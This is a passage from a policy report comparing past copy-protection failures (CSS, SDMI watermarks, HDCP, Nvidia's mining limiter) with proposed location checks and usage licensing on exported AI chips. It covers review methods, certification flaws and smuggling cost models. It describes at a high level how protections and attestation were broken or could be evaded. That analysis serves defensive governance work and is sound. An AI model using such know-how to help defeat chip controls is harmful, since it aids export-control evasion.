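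The resulting program, DeCSS, let anyone with a DVD drive copy a film to a computer. The copy was "virtually identical" to the original in quality, and the program was fairly easy to use. Hundreds of websites offered DeCSS by the end of the year. The studios demanded that the sites remove it, but some refused.

Each player had to be able to open any film, so secrets taken from one badly protected player exposed films from every studio, however well other manufacturers had hidden theirs. Secrets were especially hard to hide in a program on a home computer, because the computer's owner could examine the program for as long as they liked.

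The studios could not practically repair the protection. They could change it on future DVDs, but not on the discs they had already sold, and a completely new scheme would not have worked on customers' existing players. The trial court found that the studios now had to develop costly new safeguards.

The studios won their lawsuit anyway. The defendants argued that CSS did not "effectively" control access, as the DMCA required, because Johansen had broken it so easily. The trial judge rejected this as spurious. Under the statute, a measure qualifies if it normally requires the copyright owner's authority to open the work, however easy it is to break. The law therefore protected weak schemes as fully as strong ones and gave designers no additional reason to test their schemes.

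### The music industry's public challenge

The record companies tried testing in public before choosing a technology. Their consortium, the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), was considering watermarks, which are small changes to a recording that listeners should not notice but a device can detect. A compliant device would use the watermark to recognise protected music and reject a copy that had been compressed, as people usually did before sharing songs online.

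From 15 September to 8 October 2000, SDMI invited the public to defeat six technologies: four watermarks and two systems that seemed intended to stop people compiling their own CDs. It offered $10,000 for each and received 447 submissions, according to BetaNews' *SDMI Denies Hackers Trumped Security* (2000). To defeat a watermark, entrants had to produce a clip that sounded the same but contained no detectable mark. An automatic judge on SDMI's website, called an oracle, reported whether they had succeeded.

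A team drawn mainly from Princeton and Rice universities took part but gave up any claim to the prize, because winners had to agree not to discuss their findings. *Reading Between the Lines*, by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, reports that the oracle confirmed successful attacks on all four watermarks. One of the designs closely resembled a method in a published US patent, so keeping it secret had offered little protection.

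The rules made the test easier for SDMI's technologies to pass than real use would have been. Entrants had three weeks, no documentation and no access to the software that added or detected the marks, whereas a pirate could buy a player and study it for years. The oracle also accepted only one way of beating a watermark, but Craver and colleagues thought real opponents would have another.

The team could hardly test the other two technologies. The oracle for one rejected even SDMI's own correct examples, and SDMI never fixed it after the team reported the fault. For the other, SDMI supplied no music to analyse.

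SDMI reported a more favourable result. Its director, Leonardo Chiariglione, said that three of the six technologies had survived, according to BetaNews' *SDMI Says At Least Three Technologies Survived Hacker Test* (2000). He added that one attack had succeeded but the judges could not reproduce it on other music. The Register (2000), citing the magazine Salon, quoted an unnamed source who said that all four watermarks had been broken, but that this depended on how one defined success. Part of the dispute was whether the attacks had damaged the sound too much. Craver and colleagues acknowledged that debate, though their attacks on one watermark had passed SDMI's own listening test.

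Even with these faults, the challenge revealed serious weaknesses for at most $60,000 in prizes, before manufacturers had built the new technologies into players and while SDMI could still choose something else. Stereophile's *Verance Reconfirmed as SDMI Standard* reported that SDMI's campaign had slowed almost to a stop by May 2001. SDMI never adopted a screening technology for the second phase of its plan.

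### The threat that delayed the paper

The researchers planned to present their results at a workshop in Pittsburgh in April 2001. On 9 April Matthew Oppenheim, a recording-industry executive and SDMI's secretary, wrote to Edward Felten, the Princeton professor on the team. He sent copies to the workshop's organisers and Princeton's general counsel.

In *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*, Oppenheim (2001) argued that the SDMI challenge had permitted entrants to attack the samples but not to publish what they learned. He wrote that publication "would subject your research team to enforcement actions under the DMCA". He asked the researchers to withdraw their paper and ensure that the workshop's copies were destroyed.

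Oppenheim feared that the paper would help people remove one of the tested watermarks, which was made by the company Verance and already in commercial use. The public test of this watermark had come too late, because the industry had already started selling the technology and so had more to lose from publication.

On 26 April, Felten (2001) told the workshop that the team would not present the paper, in a statement also titled *Reading Between the Lines*. The researchers went to court to establish their right to publish. In June, SDMI and the recording industry's trade association, the RIAA (2001), told the judge that they had repeatedly denied any intention to sue. They then promised not to sue over a presentation at a security conference in August, according to the EFF (2002), a digital-rights group. Craver presented the paper there, nearly four months late. IT World Canada reported that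 Felten called this a partial victory because he expected the industry to keep trying to suppress such work.

### HDCP and its master key

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video sent between devices, such as a disc player and a television, so that nobody can record a perfect copy from the cable. Intel's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (February 2000) set out the specification, which let outsiders study much of the design. Scott Crosby of Carnegie Mellon University informally published a serious weakness in May 2001, and another researcher found it independently.

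In the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection system (HDCP), a central authority used a master secret to produce different keys for each device. Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues found in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that the mathematical relationship between the keys and the master secret was too simple. Each device's keys revealed a small part of the secret, and the keys from 40 suitable devices revealed all of it. The authority sold manufacturers 10,000 sets of keys for $16,000, so 40 sets accounted for $64 of that price.

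Someone with the master secret could decrypt the video on any HDCP link, imitate any device and create new keys that other devices would accept. HDCP had a blacklist for devices whose keys had leaked, but it was useless against an attacker who could keep creating new keys. Its designers had prepared for individual keys to leak, but had not prevented an attacker from combining leaked keys to recover the master secret.

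The specification did not reveal how the authority generated its keys, but Crosby and colleagues proved that any method compatible with the published part would be insecure. Specialists already knew of the danger, as Rolf Blom had described a very similar scheme in the 1980s and recognised that users could combine their keys to defeat it.

HDCP's designers wanted a very cheap circuit, with fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic components of a digital chip. Crosby and colleagues estimated that a design using standard cryptography would need fewer than 30,000, and recommended abandoning HDCP. Most makers of monitors and televisions had not yet adopted it, so it was a good time to change.

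The industry kept using HDCP after a flaw in it was published in 2001. Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006) found no sign that the published flaw had altered Hollywood's plans. In 2010 someone posted the master key online, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*.

No update to the blacklist could repair the damage. A second version of HDCP used different cryptography, but devices that supported only the first version remained exposed. Cryptography Engineering's *A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1* (2012) found no serious outside review of the replacement either.

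### A device in its opponent's hands

Copy protection has to let customers watch a film while preventing them from copying it. The player must contain everything needed to decrypt the film, so anyone who owns the player has it too, however well the manufacturer has hidden it.

Crosby's first note on the HDCP flaw, *hdcp weakness*, lists several possible remedies and ends with giving up, on the grounds that no design survives an opponent who can examine the hardware. That claim is too sweeping, because tamper-resistant hardware can make an attack slow and expensive, and an expensive attack that compromises only one device may do little harm.

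With CSS, the secrets from one player opened every disc. HDCP gave each device its own keys, but the keys were all derived mathematically from a common source, so an attacker with the keys from 40 devices could compromise all the others. Separate keys limit the damage from a break only if an attacker cannot use some of them to work out the rest.

The number of manufacturers increases the risk when any one product can expose the whole scheme. If each of *n* products has an independent chance *p* of leaking the secret, then

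chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 100 products independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the secret, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why every licensee's promise of confidentiality is a weak safeguard.

Once a break is written as software, people can use it without the skill needed to find it. Johansen and his collaborators had to reverse-engineer a DVD player, but anyone who downloaded DeCSS could just run it. A film pirate could also decrypt a film once and share it with people who had no DVD drive or special software.

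### Whether breakable protection can still pay

Copyright owners reply that copy protection can be worth having even if experts can break it. It may discourage ordinary customers from copying, or delay copying long enough for the owner to make money.

CSS, the copy protection on DVDs, may have repaid its cost by persuading the studios to enter the market, whatever its technical strength. The studios would not release films digitally until they had protection that satisfied them, and DVDs soon became an important source of revenue. Even after DeCSS, a program that decrypted CSS, had spread, the trial court had "only indirect evidence" that it had helped piracy.

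But the lack of measured harm could also mean that CSS had deterred little piracy. Films were very large files and internet connections were slow, which limited piracy with or without encryption. The court expected the threat to grow as connections improved.

The argument about delay also depends on whether the protection can be restored after someone breaks it. A film earns much of its money soon after release, so a scheme that delayed the copying of each new film by a few months could be valuable. CSS delayed copying only once, until 1999, after which people could use DeCSS on a new DVD the day it went on sale.

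HDCP's nine years of use after Crosby's discovery are similarly hard to interpret. The effort of collecting 40 sets of keys may have deterred attackers. Pirates also had little need to record video from a cable when they could copy the disc.

Any benefit has to be weighed against the burden on honest users, who cannot avoid a control as easily as pirates can. Copycode would have blocked some lawful recordings, yet a $100 circuit defeated it. A 1989 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which Kastenmeier cited, concluded that banning home taping might cost the public more than it saved the music industry. The broadcast flag would probably have stopped librarians at North Carolina State University from helping a Spanish teacher put short television clips online for distance-learning students. The FCC did not dispute that this use was lawful.

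## Whether this history applies to AI chips

Opponents of a chip mandate can cite Clipper, DVDs and HDCP to argue that people will also break the controls on AI chips, and do enough damage to defeat the mandate's purpose. Their argument is that outsiders broke the earlier controls for general reasons rather than by unusual luck, and that AI chips give attackers the same advantages.

The three positions on mandates differ mainly over this prediction. Someone who fully accepts it has no reason to wait for test results before rejecting a mandate, and someone who dismisses it may see little need to test. The evidence supports the early steps of the argument better than the last step, which is much weaker for location checks than for usage licensing.

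### Controls that lasted

A list of famous cases will overstate how often controls fail, because breaks make the news and there is nothing to report when a control keeps working.

Games consoles are a useful check on this, because their makers have always tried to stop owners from playing pirated games. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a talk about Microsoft's Xbox One, Chen (2019) acknowledged that people had modified every earlier console to allow piracy. Microsoft designed the Xbox One assuming that its owner would attack it physically. With the chipmaker AMD, it built a custom processor that treated everything it read from the console's memory and hard drive as untrusted.

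The Xbox One went on sale in November 2013, and its first reported break came in March 2026, according to Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked for the First Time*. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) relayed that the researcher, Markus Gaasedelen, gained complete control of the console through a weakness in the silicon that Microsoft cannot patch. But the attack works only on the original model and is impractical for widespread use, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*. Microsoft had released a new generation of consoles in 2020, so the protection held through the years when it mattered most.

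A lack of attackers may partly explain those 12 years. From 2016, Microsoft let owners run home-made programs in a separate developer mode, which removed one motive for breaking in. An attack that is too much trouble on a console costing a few hundred dollars might be worthwhile on an AI chip costing tens of thousands.

Still, the Xbox One shows that not every such control is broken quickly. A location check that lasted half as long as the Xbox One's protections might outlast a chip's usefulness to a leading AI developer.

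### Which causes of failure carry over

An exported AI chip, like a DVD player, is held by the person who may want to defeat its controls, so the historical argument is right on that point.

The threat depends on who owns the chips, and Ansari divides opponents into three tiers. Commercial firms would mostly look for software and firmware mistakes, which established techniques can in principle prevent. Well-funded groups in countries that tolerate them could also attack some chips physically. A hostile state with a specialised laboratory could take chips apart and alter them, but doing this to thousands of chips would not be worth the cost, even for a state. Ansari worries more that a state's agents might plant a flaw during design or manufacture, because such a flaw would affect a whole production run.

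Ansari concludes that protection can be imperfect as long as it makes cheating cost more than complying for the first two tiers and ensures that tampering by a state leaves evidence an inspector can find.

A second cause of failure was that one successful attack exposed every other device. This applies only partly to AI chips, because they share firmware but each has its own key. HDCP's designers also weakened it to keep its circuit small and cheap, and AI chipmakers are under similar pressure to put speed first.

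### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia's attempt to control what owners do with its chips is the closest precedent for on-chip governance. In early 2021, gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards, partly because other people wanted them for mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Miners earn money by performing enormous numbers of calculations, and the number they perform each second is called the hash rate.

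Nvidia announced in 2021 that the software for its new RTX 3060 card would recognise Ethereum mining and cut the card's hash rate by about half, and that it would sell miners a separate product (Wuebbling, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). A company spokesman said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit (TweakTown, *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*).

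About three weeks after the card went on sale, Nvidia accidentally removed the limit. A driver it released to developers contained internal code that switched the limit off, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reported that many other websites already had copies.

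Nvidia then restored the limit through a new driver, as Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported, and put a revised version on most of its current cards. Makers of mining software gradually got around the limit. In August 2021 one of them, NiceHash, announced a way to reach 70 per cent of a card's normal mining speed, and in May 2022 a way to reach full speed on nearly every model, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* tested NiceHash's new program on a card that had previously managed 77 million calculations a second, and got about 110 million.

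Two newer models had a third version of the limit. NiceHash soon recovered 90 per cent of their speed as well, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

This break was copyable, since miners only had to download a program. The limit also gave some owners a reason to run software they should not have trusted, and criminals took advantage by offering malware disguised as an unlocking tool.

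Even so, the limit may have partly worked. It made mining less profitable during the shortage, and card prices were already falling by the time of the full unlock. Tom's Hardware estimated that a miner with one high-end card would then earn about $3.50 a day and need nearly a year to recover the card's price. At half speed, it would have taken at least twice as long. Ethereum stopped using miners that September. It is unclear how many extra cards reached gamers in the meantime.

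The mining limit is a closer precedent for usage licensing than for a location check, because it had to recognise an unwanted use and slow it down. It also had to do this on a machine whose owner could install other software. Miners could evade the limit openly because they were generally breaking no law and nobody inspected them, whereas a chip smuggler risks prison and has to stay hidden.

For either kind of control, though, a review should cover more than the mechanism. Nvidia accidentally released software that turned its own limit off, and even a perfect handshake would not have kept the limit in place.

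### RAND's assessment of AI-chip security

Nvidia's data-centre chips have stronger security features than its 2021 graphics cards had, but some specialists doubt that those features are strong enough. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper on how states could check each other's AI development, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judged that the relevant features in the current and next generation of AI chips were unlikely to be robust. The paper drew partly on 18 interviews with experts.

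The industry's record was part of their reason. Individual researchers with small budgets have several times defeated the hardware security of leading companies. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component with a high certification. Some companies' records have improved, however. iPhone owners could often remove Apple's restrictions in the early and middle 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that haven't been updated for several years.

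Hardware firms also rarely engage leading security laboratories to test their products, according to academic specialists who spoke to Baker and colleagues. Intel reported that its own staff found all 21 of its hardware flaws discovered in 2024. This may be because Intel's staff are very good, or because few outsiders had enough access to find such flaws.

Nvidia had no bug bounty programme to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Companies that did have one rarely offered more than $100,000, even for the most serious hardware flaws. A smuggling ring could easily outbid that, since $100,000 is little more than the price of three H100s at the $30,000 each that Baker and colleagues assume.

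Nvidia has since announced that its chief security officer will report directly to Jensen Huang, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). This may give security more weight inside the company, but it does not bring in outside testers.

To suggest what it might cost to replace chips with irreparable flaws, Baker and colleagues took an estimate of nearly 4 million data-centre processors that Nvidia shipped in 2023 and priced them all as H100s:

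4 million × $30,000 = $120 billion.

A government might not have to order such a replacement. If it learned that smugglers could beat a location check, it could inspect more sites instead. The figure is more relevant to a flaw that endangered the chips' legitimate users, because inspections would not protect them.

RAND also applied a stricter standard than the Chip Security Act does. Baker and colleagues wanted methods that would work against a state determined to hide its activities and could confirm which code and data had produced an AI model. They thought complex mechanisms were especially likely to have flaws that could not be fixed, but acknowledged that existing ones might prove secure enough.

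A signed reply to a ping is simple by comparison, but it still depends on the chip's key staying secret. Researchers have published attacks on the attestation features of current processors, and makers generally respond that these features aren't designed to resist advanced physical attacks. Nvidia's own documents acknowledge this limit, according to Tee and Happel (2026) in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*.

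### How the cases compare

The historical argument relies on the chance that a control will be broken, and it also assumes that a break would defeat the control's purpose. Whether a break would do that depends on what the control is for and what else supports it.

| | Clipper | DVD protection and HDCP | Mining limit | Location check | Usage licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who holds the device?** | The user | The user | The user | The chip's owner | The chip's owner |
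| **What does a break gain?** | Private messages | Films that anyone can copy | Faster mining | A chip moved without an alarm | A chip that runs without permission |
| **Must it prevent or detect?** | Prevent | Prevent | Prevent | Detect | Prevent |
| **Can the maker update it?** | Hardly | Not on discs and most devices already sold | Yes, if owners cooperate | Yes, and the verifier can insist | Not the circuits |
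| **Where must someone watch?** | Any phone or computer | Millions of homes | Homes and mining sites | Data centres | Data centres |
| **Can inspectors visit?** | No | No | No | Yes, if export terms allow | Yes, until someone smuggles the chip |

Pirates can share a decrypted film with everyone, but smugglers can't copy a chip, so they have to defeat the control on each one. However, each chip is valuable enough to justify an attack that would make no sense on a DVD player.

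The most important difference is that DVD protection was meant to prevent copying, while the chip mechanisms are meant to detect smuggling. A pirate had to defeat the protection only once to copy a DVD. A smuggler who wants to move a chip without raising suspicion must leave behind something that keeps answering new messages as if it were the chip, and a deception that works this month might fail after the next update or inspection.

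Detection deters only people who fear the consequences. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of security devices for AI chips, notes that verification must be backed by a threat, such as an end to further sales. A cloud company that buys new chips every year would lose a lot if sales ended, but a front company set up for one large purchase would not, and it could let its chips stop responding as soon as they reached China.

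Usage licensing would still restrict the front company's chips, because their permissions would expire. This is a major advantage, but it means that licensing, like copy protection, has to stop an owner from using a machine in private. The owner could spend as long as they liked on each chip and would need to succeed only once per chip. The authority might notice that a chip had stopped requesting permission, but it couldn't tell from that alone whether the owner had bypassed the licensing or the chip had worn out.

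Licensing circuits are also harder to protect. Ansari suspects that the 40,000 transistors James Petrie allows for each circuit will be barely enough once designers add defences against physical attack. The maker could repair location software after sale, but not these circuits. The historical argument therefore largely applies to usage licensing.

### What inspectors can add

Film studios could not inspect their customers' DVD players. Inspecting data centres is more feasible, because there are far fewer of them than homes and a government can make access a condition of export. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that physical inspections could begin immediately, while location checks on chips probably need better protection for the chip's key. They argue more generally that access to a site can often substitute for technology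 that is not ready.

Inspectors would not always have to travel to the chips. Avellar suggests that officials could pick chips at random by serial number and require the owner to send them to a nearby US embassy or trade office within a day or two. The deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. The disruption might be small, since a study of 1,056 Nvidia processors found that operators already replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year because of faults. But embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, and an owner might send a different chip with a forged serial number.

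People can deceive inspectors on site too. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar's account of the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers in place of equipment that was already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

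A dummy server cannot sign a message, so if inspectors had switched on a few machines and requested attestation from the chips, the replicas would have failed unless the smugglers had also extracted the missing chips' keys. A smuggler who can forge the electronic reply still needs a working server to show visitors. Using both checks therefore forces a smuggler to commit two different frauds and keep them consistent.

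Avellar also recalls that international nuclear inspectors, who relied heavily on routine visits to facilities, failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. Chip inspectors have an easier task in one respect, because they can discover a violation by noticing that chips are missing from the declared data centre, without finding the hidden one. To do this, they need an accurate record of which chips should be there.

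### What a break would cost a smuggler

The cost of a break has two parts:

cost per chip = one-off cost ÷ number of chips + extra cost for each chip.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a smuggler gains $10,000 from each chip that leaves without raising an alarm. A copyable break might cost $20 million to develop and then $100 per chip to use. Another break might cost only $1 million to develop, but a laboratory would have to repeat delicate work on every chip, at $15,000 each.

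| Chips smuggled | Cost per chip if the break is copyable | Cost per chip if the laboratory must repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $20,100 | $16,000 |
| 10,000 | $2,100 | $15,100 |
| 100,000 | $300 | $15,010 |

The copyable break becomes profitable at about 2,020 chips, which is its $20 million fixed cost divided by the net gain of $9,900 per chip. The laboratory's method loses money at any scale, because the work on each chip costs more than the chip brings in.

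Making a copyable break harder to discover gives limited protection. If the one-off cost rose tenfold to $200 million, the break would still pay for itself after about 20,200 chips, and one estimate puts actual smuggling at over 450,000 chips in two years. Fast repairs could do more. If the maker closed the loophole behind the original $20 million break after smugglers had used it on 2,000 chips, the smugglers would have spent $10,100 per chip and made a small loss.

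The smuggler's gain can change as well. If it were $20,000 a chip, the laboratory would break even at 200 chips. Better enforcement could raise the gain by making smuggled chips scarcer in China. A check that is too expensive to beat this year might therefore become worth beating later, even if nobody discovers a new flaw.

Smugglers would choose the cheapest method available, which might be bribing an inspector or buying from a company that does not mind being caught. Location checks would then push smuggling towards those methods rather than end it.

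### Proposals for tamper-resistant hardware

Engineers have proposed hardware that would make physical attacks much more expensive. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a protective enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, with access to all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip. It could confirm the chip's location or, in a stricter version, enforce a licence.

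If someone tampered with the enclosure, a separate system would erase the secret keys. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses, so that a smuggler could not sell it.

Under the proposal, the guarantee processor could also block the AI chip unless the owner installed new firmware regularly, for example every three months. This would limit how long attackers could use a firmware break that can be copied to other chips, but it would also let anyone who gained control of the updates stop every chip, including those of honest users. Petrie and colleagues keep the self-destruct system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, but this doesn't protect the chips from a bad update.

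Ansari considers one enclosure easier to defend than thousands of small circuits spread across a chip, but warns that it creates a single point of failure. Nobody has shown in print how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip by handling all its traffic. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari still classed the technology as needing research.

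Tee and Happel would instead do without a secret key. Manufacturing leaves small differences between chips of the same model, which a program can measure as a kind of fingerprint. Before sale, the maker would record each chip's fingerprints for many challenges. A landmark server would later send the chip one of those challenges, check the fingerprint that came back and time the reply. In a trial on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, one run of the program identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

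A trial of 24 chips cannot establish that the method would distinguish millions, or that fingerprints stay the same as chips age and change temperature. Timing is another difficulty. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, while a ping-based check depends on milliseconds. An owner who made the program run just 1 per cent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, which is enough to hide

29 ms ÷ 2 × 200 km per ms = 2,900 km,

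more than the distance from Singapore to Hong Kong.

Tee and Happel expect that establishing the method's security would take several rounds of red-teaming, and that inside knowledge of the chips would help greatly. They developed their program largely by trial and error because chipmakers keep that knowledge secret.

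## Whether closed or open review finds more flaws

In a closed review, a few selected experts can see things that no company would publish, such as a chip's layout, its firmware source code and the factory's procedure for loading secret keys. They can learn in an afternoon from a diagram what would otherwise take months of taking a chip apart, and the design is kept from smugglers. The sponsor also pays the reviewers, so someone is certain to examine the design, whereas a published design may attract little scrutiny. For example, the Needham–Schroeder protocol was public for 17 years before anyone found its flaw.

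Open review brings in people whom the sponsor would not have thought to invite, and it does not end on the sponsor's schedule. Outsiders can also repeat one another's work, whereas the public had to trust the conclusion of the five experts who examined Clipper's Skipjack cipher. But volunteers choose their own targets and tend to pick problems that will make an interesting paper.

Nobody has run a controlled comparison of closed and open review. The evidence consists mostly of flaws that one group of reviewers missed and somebody else found later.

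### Flaws in certified chips

Certification is a common form of closed review for security hardware. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, a laboratory evaluates the product, often using confidential design documents, and a national authority issues the certificate. An evaluation assurance level (EAL) from 1 to 7 indicates how thorough the evaluation was.

Infineon, a German chipmaker, sold security chips that generated their own keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and the method is secure only if nobody can work out which two. Infineon's software found primes quickly by considering only numbers with a particular structure. That left far fewer possibilities, so an attacker could calculate many private keys from the public keys alone (CERT/CC, *Infineon RSA library does not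 properly generate RSA key pairs*, 2017).

The flaw, known as ROCA, had existed since at least 2012 in devices certified to both EAL 5+ and FIPS 140-2, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, according to SC Magazine's *ROCA vulnerability threatens RSA encrypted devices on heels of KRACK scare* (2017). Infineon's trusted platform module, a security chip for computers, held an EAL 4+ certificate, according to RSA's *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017).

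Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and two partner organisations found the flaw from the outside. They had smart cards generate many keys and looked for patterns in them, according to CRoCS's *Public disclosure* (2017), the announcement from the university's security laboratory. They estimated that recovering a 1,024-bit private key would cost $40 to $80, and a 2,048-bit key $20,000 to $40,000. Estonia alone had about 750,000 identity cards with the flaw.

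Infineon said that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had certified the key-generation software without finding any mathematical weakness. But the office routinely stated in its certification reports that it had not rated the strength of the cryptographic algorithms, so a product could earn a high certificate without anyone establishing that its keys were hard to guess. In their 2017 paper, The Return of Coppersmith's Attack, the discoverers argued that keeping the design secret had delayed discovery of the flaw and so increased the number of vulnerable devices, even though experts had analysed and certified the design.

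Another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library lasted longer. In September 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security firm, reported that the duration of one step in producing a digital signature varied slightly with secret data. Someone with the device could open it, measure its electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes using equipment that cost about $11,000, and recover the signing key. Roche called the attack EUCLEAK and demonstrated it on a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to online accounts.

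According to Roche, the flaw behind EUCLEAK went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. High-level evaluations of such chips are supposed to look for physical leaks of this kind, so EUCLEAK was within what the laboratories had to judge, whereas ROCA arguably was not. The laboratories evidently did not measure this step closely enough. Because their work is confidential, outsiders cannot tell how many of these evaluations examined the step afresh and how many relied on earlier results.

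An attack that requires stealing and opening the device is a minor worry for most YubiKey users, but the owner of an exported AI chip already has the chip. A similar flaw in the circuit that signs replies to a landmark server would let the owner copy the chip's identity to another machine, though they would have to repeat the measurements on each chip.

Certification laboratories also find flaws that makers fix before sale, and the public rarely hears about them. ROCA and EUCLEAK therefore show that a certified product can have a serious flaw for years, but they don't show what share of flaws certification catches.

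### The secret ciphers in emergency radios

The designers of TETRA, a radio system for police, ambulance crews and operators of railways and power grids, relied heavily on secrecy. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published the standard in 1995 but kept its encryption algorithms confidential. Manufacturers had to sign agreements to see them.

Midnight Blue, a Dutch security firm, extracted the algorithms from a radio and announced five vulnerabilities in July 2023. The most serious concerned TEA1, an algorithm for commercial and export use. It accepted an 80-bit key but shortened the key to 32 bits before encrypting anything, which left an eavesdropper with

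2⁸⁰ ÷ 2³² = 2⁴⁸ ≈ 281 trillion

times fewer keys to try. An ordinary computer could do that within minutes. Midnight Blue reported no such shortcut in TEA2, the algorithm for European emergency services, so a secret algorithm was not necessarily a weak one.

ETSI denied that TEA1's short key was a backdoor, as the researchers had called it. It said it had specified TETRA's security with national security agencies, and that export rules had determined the strength of the encryption. If so, the designers already knew about the short key and would have learned nothing new about it from a closed review. It was the customers who needed to know, and some of them were protecting critical infrastructure with what they had reason to think was an 80-bit cipher.

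The researchers reported the flaws to the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre in December 2021 but waited about 19 months to publish them, because TETRA had sensitive users and the flaws were difficult to fix. In October 2023 ETSI's technical committee agreed to publish TETRA's radio encryption algorithms, including newer ones meant to replace the originals.

That decision did not cover the separate end-to-end encryption that users with especially sensitive communications add to their radios. ETSI had not designed this encryption but had recommended it to users worried about TEA1. Midnight Blue extracted one version from a radio and reported in August 2025 that a variant with a nominal 128-bit key had an effective key of only 56 bits. Two years of public attention to TETRA had not exposed this weakness because the variant's design was still secret. It is unclear how many organisations used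 the variant. The researchers also found that the official fix for one of the 2023 vulnerabilities did not work.

### How NIST chooses a cipher

NIST selects ciphers by inviting anyone to submit a design, publishing the submissions and asking outsiders to attack them over several rounds. It chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) this way and adopted it in 2001. AES now protects much of the world's data.

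In 2022 NIST called for additional digital signature schemes that would withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the schemes in use today. Forty candidates entered the first round in 2023, and 14 advanced to the second in October 2024. Nine reached the third round in May 2026 after 18 months of evaluation, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). The third round should take about two years.

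Outsiders do much of the work of attacking NIST's candidate post-quantum signature schemes, though NIST's own staff also review them. Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, encouraged attempts on NIST's behalf to break the candidates and to find errors in their specifications and security proofs. NIST promises in *Round 3 Additional Signatures* to post all relevant comments in full.

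Reviewers break some candidates quickly. Suhl (2023) announced a practical forgery attack on the candidate EHTv3 in *Round 1 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT* in July 2023, the month the first round opened, with code that anyone could run. The attack needed 500,000 signatures and about 122 hours on one processor core. Other attacks only reduce the safety margin. Le, Bros and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT* that their attack cut the security of one version of the candidate SNOVA from 310 bits to about 181, but SNOVA still advanced. Several of these researchers also helped write NIST's report on the second round, so NIST's own staff were publicly attacking a candidate that NIST might adopt.

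Open review can also take a long time to find a fatal flaw. SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, had been studied publicly for several years before two researchers broke it completely in 2022, using about an hour of computing on a laptop.

Closed work can feed into an open competition. In 2022 MATZOV, the Israeli military's centre for encryption and information security, released an internal audit of leading candidates after consulting NIST. MATZOV reported improved attacks that brought the estimated security of Kyber, Saber and Dilithium below the required threshold. NIST later standardised versions of Kyber and Dilithium, now named ML-KEM and ML-DSA. In 2023 the cryptographers Léo Ducas and Ludo Pulles argued that an assumption behind this type of attack did not hold where it mattered. Publication had let other people examine the audit's reasoning, which could have misled its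 readers for much longer if it had stayed secret.

### An AI model's attack on HAWK

Ducas and Pulles also helped design HAWK, the only one of the nine signature schemes in NIST's third round that relied on lattices, regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. HAWK used a transformation to hide a highly structured lattice, so a forger had to recognise that two lattices were the same shape seen in different ways. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes this as a new approach that the designers wanted people to test seriously.

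HAWK was fast, had short signatures and needed only whole-number arithmetic. NIST liked its performance but wrote in its report that the scheme still needed "a more complete understanding" of its "relatively novel security assumptions" (quoted in Preuß Mattsson, 2026, *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*).

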